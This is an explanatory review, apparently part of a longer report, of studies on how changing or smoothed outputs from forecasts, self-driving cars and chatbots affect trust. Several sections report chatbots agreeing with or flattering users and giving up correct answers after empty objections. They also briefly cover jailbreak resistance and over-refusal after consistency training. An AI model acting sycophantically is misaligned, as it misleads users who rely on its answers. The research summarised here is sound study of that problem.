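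None of these experiments would show whether a passenger's lower trust was appropriate, because the stops would still be unrelated to the car's errors. They were also unrelated in the passenger studies, where the pods followed a script, a human driver produced both styles in the Volvo, and the shuttle repeated a fixed circuit. Oliveira, Ekman and Paddeu and their colleagues also measured trust with ratings, not with decisions about when to rely on the vehicle. To learn whether hesitation helps passengers make those decisions, researchers could adapt the flickering-light test suggested for the cockpit study. One group's car would hesitate when it was more likely to make an error, and the other's would hesitate at random. If passengers could take control, researchers could compare how often each group did so at junctions where the car was about to make an error and at junctions where it would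 have been fine.

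## Answers that change or contradict each other

A changed answer gives people more information than a car that stops and starts, because they can compare the two versions with each other and, eventually, with the facts. Whether to trust the newer version depends on what caused the change. New weather data usually improve a forecast, but a chatbot that changes its answer because a user objects without giving a reason often makes the answer worse.

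### Snow forecasts that change overnight

*The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) reports three experiments in which students advised schools on whether to close for snow. In each simulated week, participants saw a forecast on Monday for Wednesday's snowfall, and another from the same provider on Tuesday. They then recommended closing the school if they expected six inches or more, and learned how much snow fell. They started with 120 points and lost two each time they recommended closing, or six if they kept a school open and six inches or more fell. They earned cash for any points left above 72. They rated their trust on a six-point scale after each forecast and again after the outcome.

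Tuesday's forecast either repeated Monday's or differed from it, and either matched the snowfall exactly or missed by two inches. In the 16 weeks included in the analysis, Tuesday's forecast was right half the time whether or not it had changed, so a change did not indicate whether it was right.

In the first experiment, which analyzed data from 363 students, changes and errors both lowered trust, but errors lowered it much more. Cohen's d, a measure of effect size for which 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large, was 0.24 for a change and 0.79 for an error. A change lowered trust significantly only when the final forecast was right.

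That last result may come from the numbers the researchers chose. Changes before a correct final forecast were always two inches and reversed the advice about closing, while changes before a wrong one were one inch and left the advice the same. In the second experiment, with 162 students, every change was two inches, but changes before a wrong final forecast still left the advice the same. In the third, with 158 students, every change was two inches and reversed the advice, so the researchers had to make Monday's forecast correct whenever a changed Tuesday forecast was wrong.

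| Average trust after the outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final forecast right, no change | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
| Final forecast right, after a change | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Final forecast wrong, no change | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Final forecast wrong, after a change | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |
| Effect size of a change | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Effect size of an error | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.79 |

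In the third experiment, changing a forecast lowered trust whether the final forecast was right or wrong, though more when it was right. Forecasts that went from wrong to right scored 3.21 for trust, which was not statistically significantly different from the 3.11 for forecasts that were wrong both times. Forecasts that were right both times scored 3.70. Correcting a mistake therefore recovered only about 17% of the gap in trust between forecasts that were wrong both times and those that were right both times, compared with about 59% and 43% in the first two experiments.

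The students may have given changes less credit in the third experiment because the changes were less useful. In the first two experiments, a change either corrected a wrong forecast or replaced it with another wrong one. In the third, half the changes replaced a right forecast with a wrong one. The students may have noticed this, or they may have reacted to every change now reversing the advice about closing. The experiments can't separate these explanations.

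The students may not have been unfair, either. After the outcome, the researchers asked how much participants had trusted "this week's forecasts", which included Monday's. A week with a wrong forecast on Monday and a right one on Tuesday has a worse record than a week with two right forecasts. The ratings from before the outcome avoid this problem, since nobody yet knew which forecast was right, and they show smaller effects of a change (effect sizes of 0.17, 0.24 and 0.39).

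The students also knew to rely mainly on the later forecast. In the third experiment, each extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by 0.79 inches, compared with 0.13 inches for Monday's. They probably already expected later weather forecasts to be better, as they usually are outside the laboratory. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that participants might have learned during the task that Monday's forecasts were mostly wrong, but that can't explain the third experiment, in which the two forecasts were right equally often.

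Changes affected decisions too. In the second experiment, when the final forecast was four inches, students closed the school 23% of the time after a change and 9% of the time without one. When it was seven inches, they closed slightly less often after a change (91% against 95%). The extra caution at four inches saved points only because, in this task, half of the four-inch forecasts preceded six inches of snow, so students lost an average of three points by staying open and two by closing. The same was true when the forecast had not changed, so they had just as much reason to close then.

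Trust in a provider did not gradually decline as it kept changing its forecasts. Each provider either always or never changed its forecasts over a block of six weeks, and trust rose or fell steadily in only one of the 24 blocks. A change seems to have lowered trust in that week's forecast more than trust in the provider. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, however, students whose aid was prone to false alarms seemed to lose trust in the aid as a whole. One difference is that a false alarm is an error, while a changed forecast may be an improvement.

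### Chatbots that correct themselves

The snow forecasts changed without explanation, but a chatbot can explain a correction, which may make it easier to accept. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), participants talked for about 15 minutes with Drew, a friendly chatbot that asked about their day and their favorite dishes. Drew made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, a webpage, or an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry.

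| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness (1–7) | Drew's expertise (1–7) | Drop in false belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections worked about equally well, but people trusted Drew significantly more when Drew made the correction. The researchers recruited 120 people, but their published statistics correspond to a sample of 102.

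Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction repairs an error without damaging credibility. Their experiment can't establish this, because they measured trust only at the end and no group talked to a version of the chatbot that made no mistake. It shows that a chatbot loses less trust when it corrects itself than when someone else corrects it. They also cite work by Bluvstein and colleagues that did include an error-free comparison. In that work, agents that corrected themselves seemed more capable and more humanlike than agents that had made no error.

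It is hard to say how much of Drew's advantage was deserved. A system that can find its own mistakes is more useful than one that can't, so rating it higher makes sense. But the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction. One participant took the correction as a sign that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong." Someone who believes this may stop checking Drew's other claims, assuming Drew will catch any errors.

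People who had told Drew more about themselves also changed their beliefs more when Drew corrected the claim. The correlation was 0.38, but close to zero when the correction came from Dr. Kerry or the webpage. Since Drew never "corrected" a true statement, the experiment can't show whether people who felt close to the chatbot would have accepted a false correction just as readily.

### Chatbots that side with the user

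Unlike Drew's correction, many real reversals depend on what the user wants to hear, since models often give way when users object. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) describes a way to separate giving in from being persuaded. It compares how often a model accepts a counterargument when a user raises it as an objection with how often the model accepts it when judging both arguments side by side. If the model accepts the argument only as an objection, the quality of the argument can't be the whole reason.

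An online experiment with 100 people tested how users react to a chatbot that simply agrees with them. Participants guessed the answers to three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. They had to check their first guess with a chatbot and could choose whether to check the other two. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to agree with them. Of the 50 people using the standard version, 47 consulted the chatbot and followed it on all three questions, compared with only 29 of the 50 using the agreeable version.

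Half of each group learned the right answer after each question. In the agreeable group, 13 of the roughly 25 people who saw the right answers kept following the chatbot, compared with 16 of the roughly 25 who didn't see them. The difference is too small to show that seeing the errors mattered. Many people seem to have lost trust because of the flattery itself. Of the 16 who kept following the chatbot without seeing the right answers, 15 said its answers were neither reliable nor accurate.

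Participants who kept using the chatbot may seem to have relied on it too much, but it agreed with every guess, so following it led to the same answer as ignoring it. The problem was that it gave them no help. The experiment also didn't involve a reversal, because the chatbot agreed from the start and never changed its answer. Its agreement was exaggerated, and many participants blamed the special instructions rather than language models in general.

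In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) tested something closer to a reversal. They had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that gave a balanced overview and then asked for their opinion. The chatbot then shifted to agree with half of the participants and kept presenting both sides to the rest. Sun and Wang also varied whether it praised the user ("That's an excellent point!") or kept a neutral tone.

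| Rated authenticity (1–7) | Stayed balanced | Moved to the user's side |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral tone | 3.71 | 4.09 |

Shifting toward the user's view made the chatbot seem more authentic when it was neutral, but less authentic when it praised the user. In the researchers' statistical model, authenticity predicted trust, so a chatbot that comes to agree with users without praising them may gain their trust. Some participants may not have noticed the shift. When asked whether the chatbot's opinions seemed to shift toward theirs, participants gave an average rating of 4.58 out of 7 when the opinions did shift and 4.01 when they didn't. The topic has no right answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone trusted the chatbot too much.

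Other research also suggests that agreement can raise trust. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews work in which people who sought help with personal conflicts trusted agreeable models more, considered them less biased, and became less willing to repair the conflict. Perhaps people who ask for a fact want new information and notice when a chatbot only repeats their guess, while people who ask about a quarrel take agreement as a sign of good judgment. That would explain the different results, but the studies differed in too many other ways to confirm it.

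None of these experiments measured whether users relied on a chatbot's new answer after it abandoned a factual answer in response to an objection. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues' sessions with ChatGPT, in which some participants became less confident after ChatGPT changed an answer and more confident after it repeated one several times. One participant rejected an answer after noticing an inconsistency and said, "I don't trust it as much."

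Asking again rarely helped participants, though. When they repeated 47 tasks with suggested prompts such as "I think you are wrong. Try again", they gave the same final answer in 44. They corrected a wrong answer in the other three, and in two of those, ChatGPT had switched from a wrong answer to a right one.

### Several answers at once

Designers can show several of a chatbot's answers together, so users can see variation without waiting for the chatbot to change its answer. In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages from an AI assistant. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany.

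When the passages disagreed, people rated the assistant's capacity lower. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as how many of the passages were right, comprehension scores were higher when the passages disagreed, although the raw scores were similar. The improvement was clear with two passages but not with three. Several participants said the disagreement had made them stop and read more carefully.

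The effect on reliance was less encouraging. Lee and colleagues counted how many people gave up their own initial answer when it differed from the answer in most of the passages. These are the results for people who read three:

| | Started wrong, most passages right | Started right, most passages wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All three passages agreed | 11 of 12 switched (92%) | 8 of 9 switched (89%) |
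| One passage disagreed | 27 of 38 switched (71%) | 11 of 16 switched (69%) |

A dissenting passage made people about 20 percentage points less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong. Suppose 100 people disagree with the majority, which is right for 70 of them and wrong for 30. A fall of 20 points means 14 fewer people switch to the right answer and six fewer switch to the wrong one, for a net loss of eight correct answers. The same fall would help if the majority were usually wrong. The groups were small and everyone answered the same question, so the true effects could differ considerably. But disagreement did not appear to help people tell a right majority from a wrong one.

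People who saw no disagreement almost always adopted the answer they read. Of the 57 who started with a different answer and then read a single passage or only matching ones, 54 switched.

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, found a similar pull toward agreement in panels of separate AI advisers. They asked 348 people to make predictions, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five models that were each right 70% of the time. People were more accurate with three advisers than with one, but five brought no further gain. Unanimous panels led people to rely too much on the advice, a single dissenter reduced the pressure to conform, and widely divided panels confused people.

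It is reasonable to rely somewhat more on a unanimous panel than on a single adviser. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, all three will be right in 34.3% of cases and all three wrong in 2.7%, so a unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. If they split two to one, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single adviser. When one adviser dissents, it therefore makes sense to trust the majority as much as a single adviser, but no more.

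In practice, advisers often share errors. Tsuchiya and Baba trained their advisers on the same data, and repeated answers from one chatbot have even more in common. In the test by Cicek and colleagues, GPT-5 mini was only slightly more accurate than usual when it gave the same answer ten times. The panel experiment also can't fully separate the effect of disagreement from that of difficulty, because the researchers didn't assign the amount of disagreement, and advisers may disagree more about hard cases.

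The answer a model gives most often can mislead. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed participants one or ten answers from GPT-4 to the same prompt. One prompt was a puzzle that asked who has an elder brother, given that Keira and Clarissa have brothers, Olive has a sister, Keira is the oldest in her family, and Clarissa and Olive are the youngest in theirs. The right answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers reproduced in the paper open by naming Keira, and two open by naming Clarissa.

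A user who picked the most common answer would wrongly choose Keira. Reading the reasoning would help, because five of the eight wrong answers contradict themselves by also stating that Keira's brother must be younger than her. Neither of the answers that open with Clarissa has this contradiction. In this example, contradictions within an answer were better evidence of error than disagreement between answers.

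Participants interpreted the disagreement in opposite ways. One, who saw different answers to the puzzle, concluded the model had "no idea what it's talking about." Another, who had asked who invented the lightbulb, thought the varied answers showed how much the model knew. A third said that if the main answer stayed the same, they wouldn't check it on Google. Seeing ten answers had no significant effect on trust as measured by questionnaires, but with only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

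### Contradictions within one answer

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence that people can use a contradiction to avoid a wrong answer. After the ChatGPT sessions, they ran an experiment in which 308 people each answered eight hard two-choice questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants never learned which. Some answers came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

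Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3% when it was consistent, so their final answers were correct 30.3% and 16.7% of the time, respectively.

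People agreed with about 73% of the wrong answers when they were given no explanation. The contradictions therefore did little more than cancel the explanations' persuasive effect, and most people still accepted the wrong answer.

The contradictions occurred naturally, rather than by random assignment, in the explanations for three questions, which may have been easier than the other nine. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions would also have led people to reject right answers. The drop in agreement shows less overreliance on wrong answers, but not that people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

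The details in these three contradictory explanations warned people and also contained the right answer. In the first, dividing 213 by 430 gives just under half, which settles the question. The second claimed that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third said that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but then mentioned echidnas as another. A contradiction between two dates that the reader can't check would warn the reader without showing what the right answer is.

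Links to sources let people check Theta's answers. When answers came without an explanation, adding links raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. This is better evidence of appropriate reliance than the result for contradictions, because reliance moved in the right direction for both right and wrong answers and the researchers assigned the links at random. In their comments, 45 people said they rejected Theta's answer when it conflicted with a source. But 189 of the 308 people never opened a link, and those who did still got most of the questions wrong when Theta was wrong.

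People also have to notice a contradiction before they can use it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined how people judge chains of reasoning that contain deliberate errors. Participants' trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's conclusion, even when the reasoning was flawed, and those who agreed more detected fewer errors. A contradiction may therefore be least effective as a warning when the wrong answer matches what the reader already believes.

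Some models now show their reasoning, including where they stop to check or revise it. In tests of *ReTrace* (2025), a tool that turns this reasoning into diagrams, some participants became more doubtful after seeing repeated self-checks and hesitations. Most others said understanding the reasoning made them more confident. Participants judged 89% to 94% of the items correctly in every version, so the test was too easy to show whether the doubts were useful.

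Parts of a single AI system can also disagree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with help from an AI that combined separate assessments of each car's photos and technical specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its two assessments agreed.

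Seeing that the assessments agreed made participants follow the advice more, although agreement was not evidence that the advice was right. They followed it no more or less when they saw that the assessments disagreed. Participants were right to ignore the disagreement in this experiment, but they had no way to know that. They might also have ignored it if it had been a sign of error.

Following the advice more when the assessments agreed wasn't necessarily a mistake. The AI was right three times out of four, so someone who judged prices correctly only 60% of the time would gain by following it more often. But they would gain just as much by doing so when the assessments disagreed. Showing the parts of an AI's judgment can increase reliance in some cases and not in others, even when the advice is equally useful in both.

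### When to accept the new answer

A reversal is useful to people who can tell what caused it. Suppose a chatbot reverses its answers to 200 yes-or-no questions, of which the user alone would get 60% right. It reverses 100 answers after finding new evidence, and 80 of the new answers are right. It reverses the other 100 because the user objected without giving a reason, and only 28 of those new answers are right, which matches the estimate for GPT-4 in the experiment by Laban and colleagues.

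| What the user does | Right after new evidence | Right after an empty objection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the new answer | 80 | 28 | 108 |
| Always keeps the first answer | 20 | 72 | 92 |
| Always decides alone | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Accepts the new answer only after new evidence, and otherwise keeps the first | 80 | 72 | 152 |

A user who reacts to every reversal by deciding alone avoids most of the bad changes, but loses 20 right answers by rejecting evidence-based corrections. A system can therefore lose trust by improving its answers. With the snow forecasts, people similarly trusted a corrected forecast less than one that had been right from the start, even though both ended with the right number.

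When a chatbot changes its answer after a user objects, the user has more information about the reason than the pedestrian who can't tell why a car has stopped. The user wrote the objection, so they know whether it contained any evidence. If the chatbot cites a document it hadn't used before, they can open it. A fluent explanation is a weaker reason to accept the change, because a model can also write one for a wrong answer.

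When contradictions appear side by side, it matters most whether the user can resolve them. Anyone with a calculator could use Theta's population figures to reject the wrong answer. But when two passages name different countries, a user who knows nothing about Nobel Prizes can only guess, follow the majority, or choose the passage that sounds better.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people were easier to persuade when they had been less confident before talking to the assistant. On the final question, participants' accuracy was 51% before the conversation and 47% afterwards. For an unsure user, a contradiction is most useful as a reason to look for another source, since asking the same chatbot again may only produce a third answer.

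## How designers smooth behavior

Designers can often smooth a system's behavior, which means making it steadier than the estimates behind it. They can have a chatbot answer a question several times in the background and show only the most common reply. They can also keep a car from braking every time its estimate of the risk briefly rises.

Designers have good reasons to smooth behavior. Passengers dislike jolts, and pedestrians need to predict what a car will do next. Frequent false alarms slow people down and distract them from other work, as they did in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues. Wavering can also cause collisions. *SanD-Planner* (2026) describes a robot that came to an obstacle it could pass on either side. With no information about its previous plan, the robot kept switching between the two routes and eventually collided.

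What people lose through smoothing depends on what the designer changes. Averaging can make the estimate more accurate. A waiting period delays the response without changing the estimate. Showing everyone the same stored answer changes only what users see, and the model remains as uncertain as before.

### Averaging over time

The center of a hurricane wobbles as it moves, but the wobbles rarely last more than a few hours and don't represent the storm's overall motion. Guidance from the World Meteorological Organization therefore favors a smoothed track when forecasters reconstruct a storm's path. In this case, smoothing brings the estimate closer to the overall motion that forecasters want to know.

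Averaging also helps the car described earlier, whose risk estimates are noisy. The car brakes when its estimate is above 0.50, and the true risk is 0.48. If it averages its last five estimates, which cover half a second, the standard deviation of the random error falls from 0.05 to 0.022. The car then brakes needlessly 19% of the time instead of 34%, and switches 1.4 times a second instead of 4.5.

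Averaging slows the response because old estimates stay in the average after the situation has changed. If the risk rises to 0.53, the car takes about 0.3 seconds on average to start braking, compared with 0.14 seconds without averaging. Averaging also mostly removes real changes that are much shorter than the averaging period.

Averaging also works less well when successive errors are similar. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five estimates reduces the standard deviation by only 8%, compared with 55% for independent errors. Averaging does not remove a constant error, so the car with the dirty sensor will waver even less but still be wrong.

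The best averaging period depends on the situation. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center estimate a storm's current motion by averaging over the previous 6, 12 or 18 hours (Zelinsky and Pasch, 2023, *Tropical Cyclone Track Prediction*). They use a shorter period when they know the storm is changing course and a longer one when they are unsure where its center is.

### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

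Hysteresis changes how the system acts on an estimate without changing the estimate itself. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents that run a simulated chemical plant, uses it for alarms. With a limit of 80 degrees and a hysteresis of 2, for example, an alarm would start at 80 and clear only below 78. A temperature that hovers around 80 then causes one long alarm instead of many short ones.

Suppose the noisy car starts braking when its estimate is above 0.55 and releases the brakes when its estimate is below 0.45. At a true risk of 0.48, 8.1% of estimates are above the upper threshold and 27.4% are below the lower one. The car therefore switches on average 2 × 0.081 × 0.274 / (0.081 + 0.274) times per update, or about 1.25 times a second.

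The table compares this with other rules. The car should not brake at a risk of 0.48 but should brake at 0.53, so the ideal figures in the third and fourth columns are 0% and 100%. The waits apply when the risk rises at a random moment while the car isn't braking.

| Rule | Switches per second at 0.48 | Time braking at 0.48 | Time braking at 0.53 | Average wait if risk rises to 0.53 | Average wait if risk rises to 0.80 |
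|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold at 0.50 | 4.5 | 34% | 73% | 0.14 s | 0.10 s |
| Average of the last five estimates | 1.4 | 19% | 91% | 0.3 s | 0.10 s |
| Start above 0.55, stop below 0.45 | 1.25 | 23% | 86% | 0.29 s | 0.10 s |
| Start after three estimates in a row above 0.50 | 0.5 | 4% | 38% | 0.53 s | 0.26 s |
| Keep each decision for at least one second | 0.9 | 47% | 55% | 0.52 s | 0.48 s |

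Hysteresis makes the car start braking 0.15 seconds later when the risk rises to 0.53. At 50 km/h, the car travels about two meters in that time. But once it starts braking, it rarely releases the brakes by mistake, so it spends more time braking when it should. If the risk rises to 0.80, hysteresis adds no noticeable delay, because almost every estimate is above both thresholds.

A designer can also choose which mistake to accept. If the car starts braking when the risk rises above 0.50 and stops when it falls below 0.40, it responds as quickly as it would with a single threshold. But at a risk of 0.48, it brakes needlessly 86% of the time. The plant's alarms follow this pattern, which suits them because a late alarm is usually worse than one that lasts too long.

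Hysteresis hides any change between the two thresholds. Someone who sees the car braking steadily can't tell whether the estimated risk is 0.46 or 0.90. Two cars with the same estimate of 0.50 may also behave differently, because one was already braking and the other wasn't.

### Waiting periods and minimum holding times

A system can also avoid reacting to noise by waiting for confirmation. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019), on software that predicts problems in business processes, proposes an alarm that sounds only if the predicted probability of trouble stays above a threshold for several updates in a row. The car that waits for three high estimates follows the same rule. It almost never brakes needlessly, but it brakes only 38% of the time when the risk is 0.53, because a single low estimate restarts the count.

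Hospitals also have to choose between faster alarms and fewer false ones. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) reports that in one intensive care unit, a 14-second delay before an alarm reduced false alarms by 50%, and a 19-second delay reduced alarms by 67%. The same delay applies when a patient is really getting worse. For blood oxygen, hospitals could lower the alarm limit instead, but that may allow more episodes in which a patient's oxygen is too low.

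Waiting makes more sense when a later decision might replace a bad one before it matters. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) notes that driving models may replan every 100 milliseconds, so a new plan can replace a faulty one before the car has followed much of it. The paper therefore tests a monitor that combines its results for five successive plans, covering 0.4 seconds, to find faults that persist.

A minimum holding time, or dwell time, delays the next switch after a system makes a decision. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains why engineers use one for a vehicle that can switch between a high-performance controller and a safer one. Even if each controller is stable by itself, switching rapidly between them can make the vehicle unstable. The dwell time lets the vehicle settle before it switches again.

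In the car example, holding each decision for at least one second reduces switching to 0.9 times a second but raises needless braking from 34% to 47% of the time. The car holds mistaken decisions as long as correct ones, and its response to a serious danger is the slowest in the table. A designer could let the car break the rule in an emergency, but the car would need a reliable way to recognize one.

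*A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) proves that hysteresis can guarantee a holding time without a timer in systems whose scores change continuously. If a score changes by at most 0.05 per second, it takes at least two seconds to cross a gap of 0.10 between thresholds. The noisy car lacks this guarantee because its estimate can jump across the gap in one update.

### Keeping to a plan and limiting jerk

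Designers can make a robot keep its current route unless a new one is clearly better. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) describes how tiny rounding differences can make a simulated robot waver between two equally good corridors. Howard's remedies include requiring a minimum improvement before the robot switches and having it commit to each plan for a short time.

With a margin of 0.05, the car in the earlier parked-van example would keep its plan to pass the van until waiting scored at least 0.05 higher than passing. The car misses some small improvements, but if the scores are accurate, it never stays with a plan that is worse by more than the margin.

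The scores may be inaccurate, though, if they depend too much on the old plan. *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined the planner from *Don't Shake the Wheel*, which uses earlier plans to steady new ones. In one scene from recorded data, its planned path was still good three seconds ahead. But the planner had carried forward an outdated plan, and six seconds ahead the path ran into the predicted position of another vehicle.

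An old plan is most likely to mislead when a car brakes, stops or moves off again, because the plan is based on the earlier speed. Liu and colleagues built a planner that can give an old plan less weight when it no longer fits. In their tests, storing one previous step led to fewer predicted collisions and, on average, steadier plans than storing two or four.

A safer planner is not always steadier, so a designer who judges planners only by their steadiness may reject the better one. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) describes how training on more varied examples raised a planner's overall score on a set of hard scenes from 50.8 to 56.1. On simulated continuations of those scenes, its collision score improved by 4.7 points, but its score for consistency between successive plans fell from 70.6 to 32.3.

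Limits on jerk smooth the movement itself. They spare passengers a jolt but lengthen the stopping distance. From 50 km/h, the gentler of the two cars compared earlier needs about 42 meters to stop, while the other needs about 34.

A limit on jerk can also make it harder for passengers to feel when a car's predictions are uncertain. The planner in *Efficient Hybrid Hard-Soft Signal Temporal Logic MPC for Driving under Multimodal Uncertainty* (2026) can postpone a decision when it is unclear what a nearby road user will do. This can happen when the probabilities of that person's two most likely moves differ by less than 0.25. After checking that a simple command will keep the car at a safe distance and within the jerk limit, the planner applies it for a tenth of a second, so a passenger may feel nothing unusual.

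### Hurricane forecasts that move gradually

Human forecasters also smooth what they publish. The National Hurricane Center normally issues a new forecast every six hours, and the previous forecast strongly constrains the next one. Zelinsky and Pasch explain that a large change can damage the center's credibility if forecasters later have to reverse it. Forecasters call this back-and-forth "windshield wipering". They usually change a forecast in small steps and would rather lag a little behind events than reverse repeatedly.

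Hurricane Dennis in 2005 is an example. The official forecast had the storm heading for the far west of the Florida Panhandle when the computer models shifted sharply west, toward New Orleans. The forecasters moved their track only as far as Alabama. Twelve hours later, most of the models moved back east, and the official forecast was very close to the storm's actual path.

Changing a forecast gradually can also leave it lagging behind the models. *Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown, 2011) reproduces the National Hurricane Center's forecasts for Hurricane Irene. As the models' tracks moved east on August 21 and 22, forecasters twice moved the official track east too, but left it west of the models' average. Two days later, the models jumped farther offshore and then came back toward the official track within 12 hours, so on that occasion the forecasters' caution avoided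 an unnecessary change.

If forecasters think the models have overreacted, a smaller change is their best estimate. But if they think the models are right and move only part of the way to avoid looking indecisive, they are smoothing only the display, and the forecast they publish is less accurate than their own estimate. In Irene's case, the forecasters stated in the written discussion that their track lay west of the models' average, but readers couldn't tell this from the track on the map alone.

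Partial changes also make the next forecast predictable. Suppose the models' predicted track shifts 100 km east and stays there, and the forecasters close half of the remaining gap every six hours, moving their own track 50 km, then 25, then 12.5. Anyone who sees the models can predict that the next change will also be to the east, so the published forecast doesn't reflect all the available information.

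*Forecasting Tropical Cyclones* (Lipiec, 2020) reports that the center's four-day track forecasts in the Atlantic had been more accurate and more consistent than specific models over the previous three years. This doesn't show that gradual changes improve accuracy, because the forecasters also combine several models and correct them using their own expertise.

A steady forecast can still be inaccurate. In *Jumpiness in Ensemble Forecasts of Atlantic Tropical Cyclone Tracks*, Richardson, Cloke and colleagues (2024) studied forecasts from three weather centers, each of which runs its model many times with slightly different starting conditions. For forecasts three to four and a half days ahead, the correlation between the size of the latest change in the forecast and its error ranged from −0.01 to 0.42. The spread among a center's runs was usually a better guide to error, with correlations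 between 0.27 and 0.67.

Over a whole series of forecasts, the total amount of change was more closely correlated with error (0.54 to 0.67). One likely reason is that a forecast that starts far from the truth has further to move. A measure focused on back-and-forth changes had correlations with error of −0.30 to −0.01, so the forecasts that reversed most were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Richardson and colleagues advise against treating consistency as a reason for confidence. They suggest combining forecasts from different centers, which can reduce jumps and has improved track forecasts in earlier research.

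The main argument for gradual changes is public confidence. In *Improved "First-Guess" Forecast Guidance for National Hurricane Center Forecasters*, Zelinsky, Onderlinde and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason official forecasts need continuity. They are developing software that takes consistency into account when it drafts a forecast. In the snow experiments, however, errors usually lowered trust more than changes did. Burgeno and Joslyn concluded that forecasters should not sacrifice accuracy for consistency.

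### Majority votes and stored answers

A designer can make a chatbot more consistent by having it answer the same question several times and showing the most common answer. For the model described earlier, which answers "true" 60% of the time, the majority vote over 15 independent answers is "true" 79% of the time. Two users then get different answers 34% of the time instead of 48%.

The vote helps if "true" is right, but if "true" is wrong, it raises the chance of a wrong answer from 60% to 79%. Voting makes the model's most common answer even more frequent and discards the minority answers that would have shown users that its answers vary.

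Smoothing cannot correct an error that the model makes every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sampled 15 more answers to each question that a model had answered wrongly, and called the error self-consistent if all the answers had the same meaning. In two families of models from 2024, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

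These errors are hard to detect with any method that treats agreement as a sign of correctness. One such method measures how much the sampled answers vary in meaning. Given one right and one wrong answer, it picked out the wrong one 82% to 92% of the time when the error was inconsistent, but only 36% to 54% of the time when the error was self-consistent. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

A second model is more useful for detecting self-consistent errors than more answers from the first. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding evidence from another model improved detection in most tests.

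Reusing stored answers makes a chatbot more consistent without making it more accurate. Suppose the French website that Chen and colleagues studied always reused stored answers. The model with the 60–40 split would then give everyone the same reply, with a 40% chance that it was "false". On average, users would get as many wrong answers as before. But for any one question, they would all get the right answer or all get the wrong one, so users who compared answers would find no disagreement to warn them.

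### Training a model to answer consistently

Training can make a model less likely to change its answer. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked a model a plain question and recorded its answer. They then added an irrelevant cue, such as a user's preference for a wrong option, and trained the model to give its original answer anyway. In another version, they trained the model to keep its internal activity, rather than its words, the same with and without the cue.

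Both versions made the models less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer, without lowering their accuracy on ordinary questions. The Google DeepMind researchers also used the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. On one test, training on the original answers cut the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model became less likely to answer harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

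A newer method trains the model on its own current answers instead of a fixed set. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) give a model a question that includes a user's wrong suggestion, and the model answers it. A frozen copy of the model, given the question without the suggestion, calculates how likely it would be to write each word of that answer. Training then moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's.

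Across three models, the newer method reduced the rate at which they adopted the user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%, while the older method reduced it to 11.2%. The older method also lowered one model's score on a math test by 28 points, a kind of damage the newer method largely avoided.

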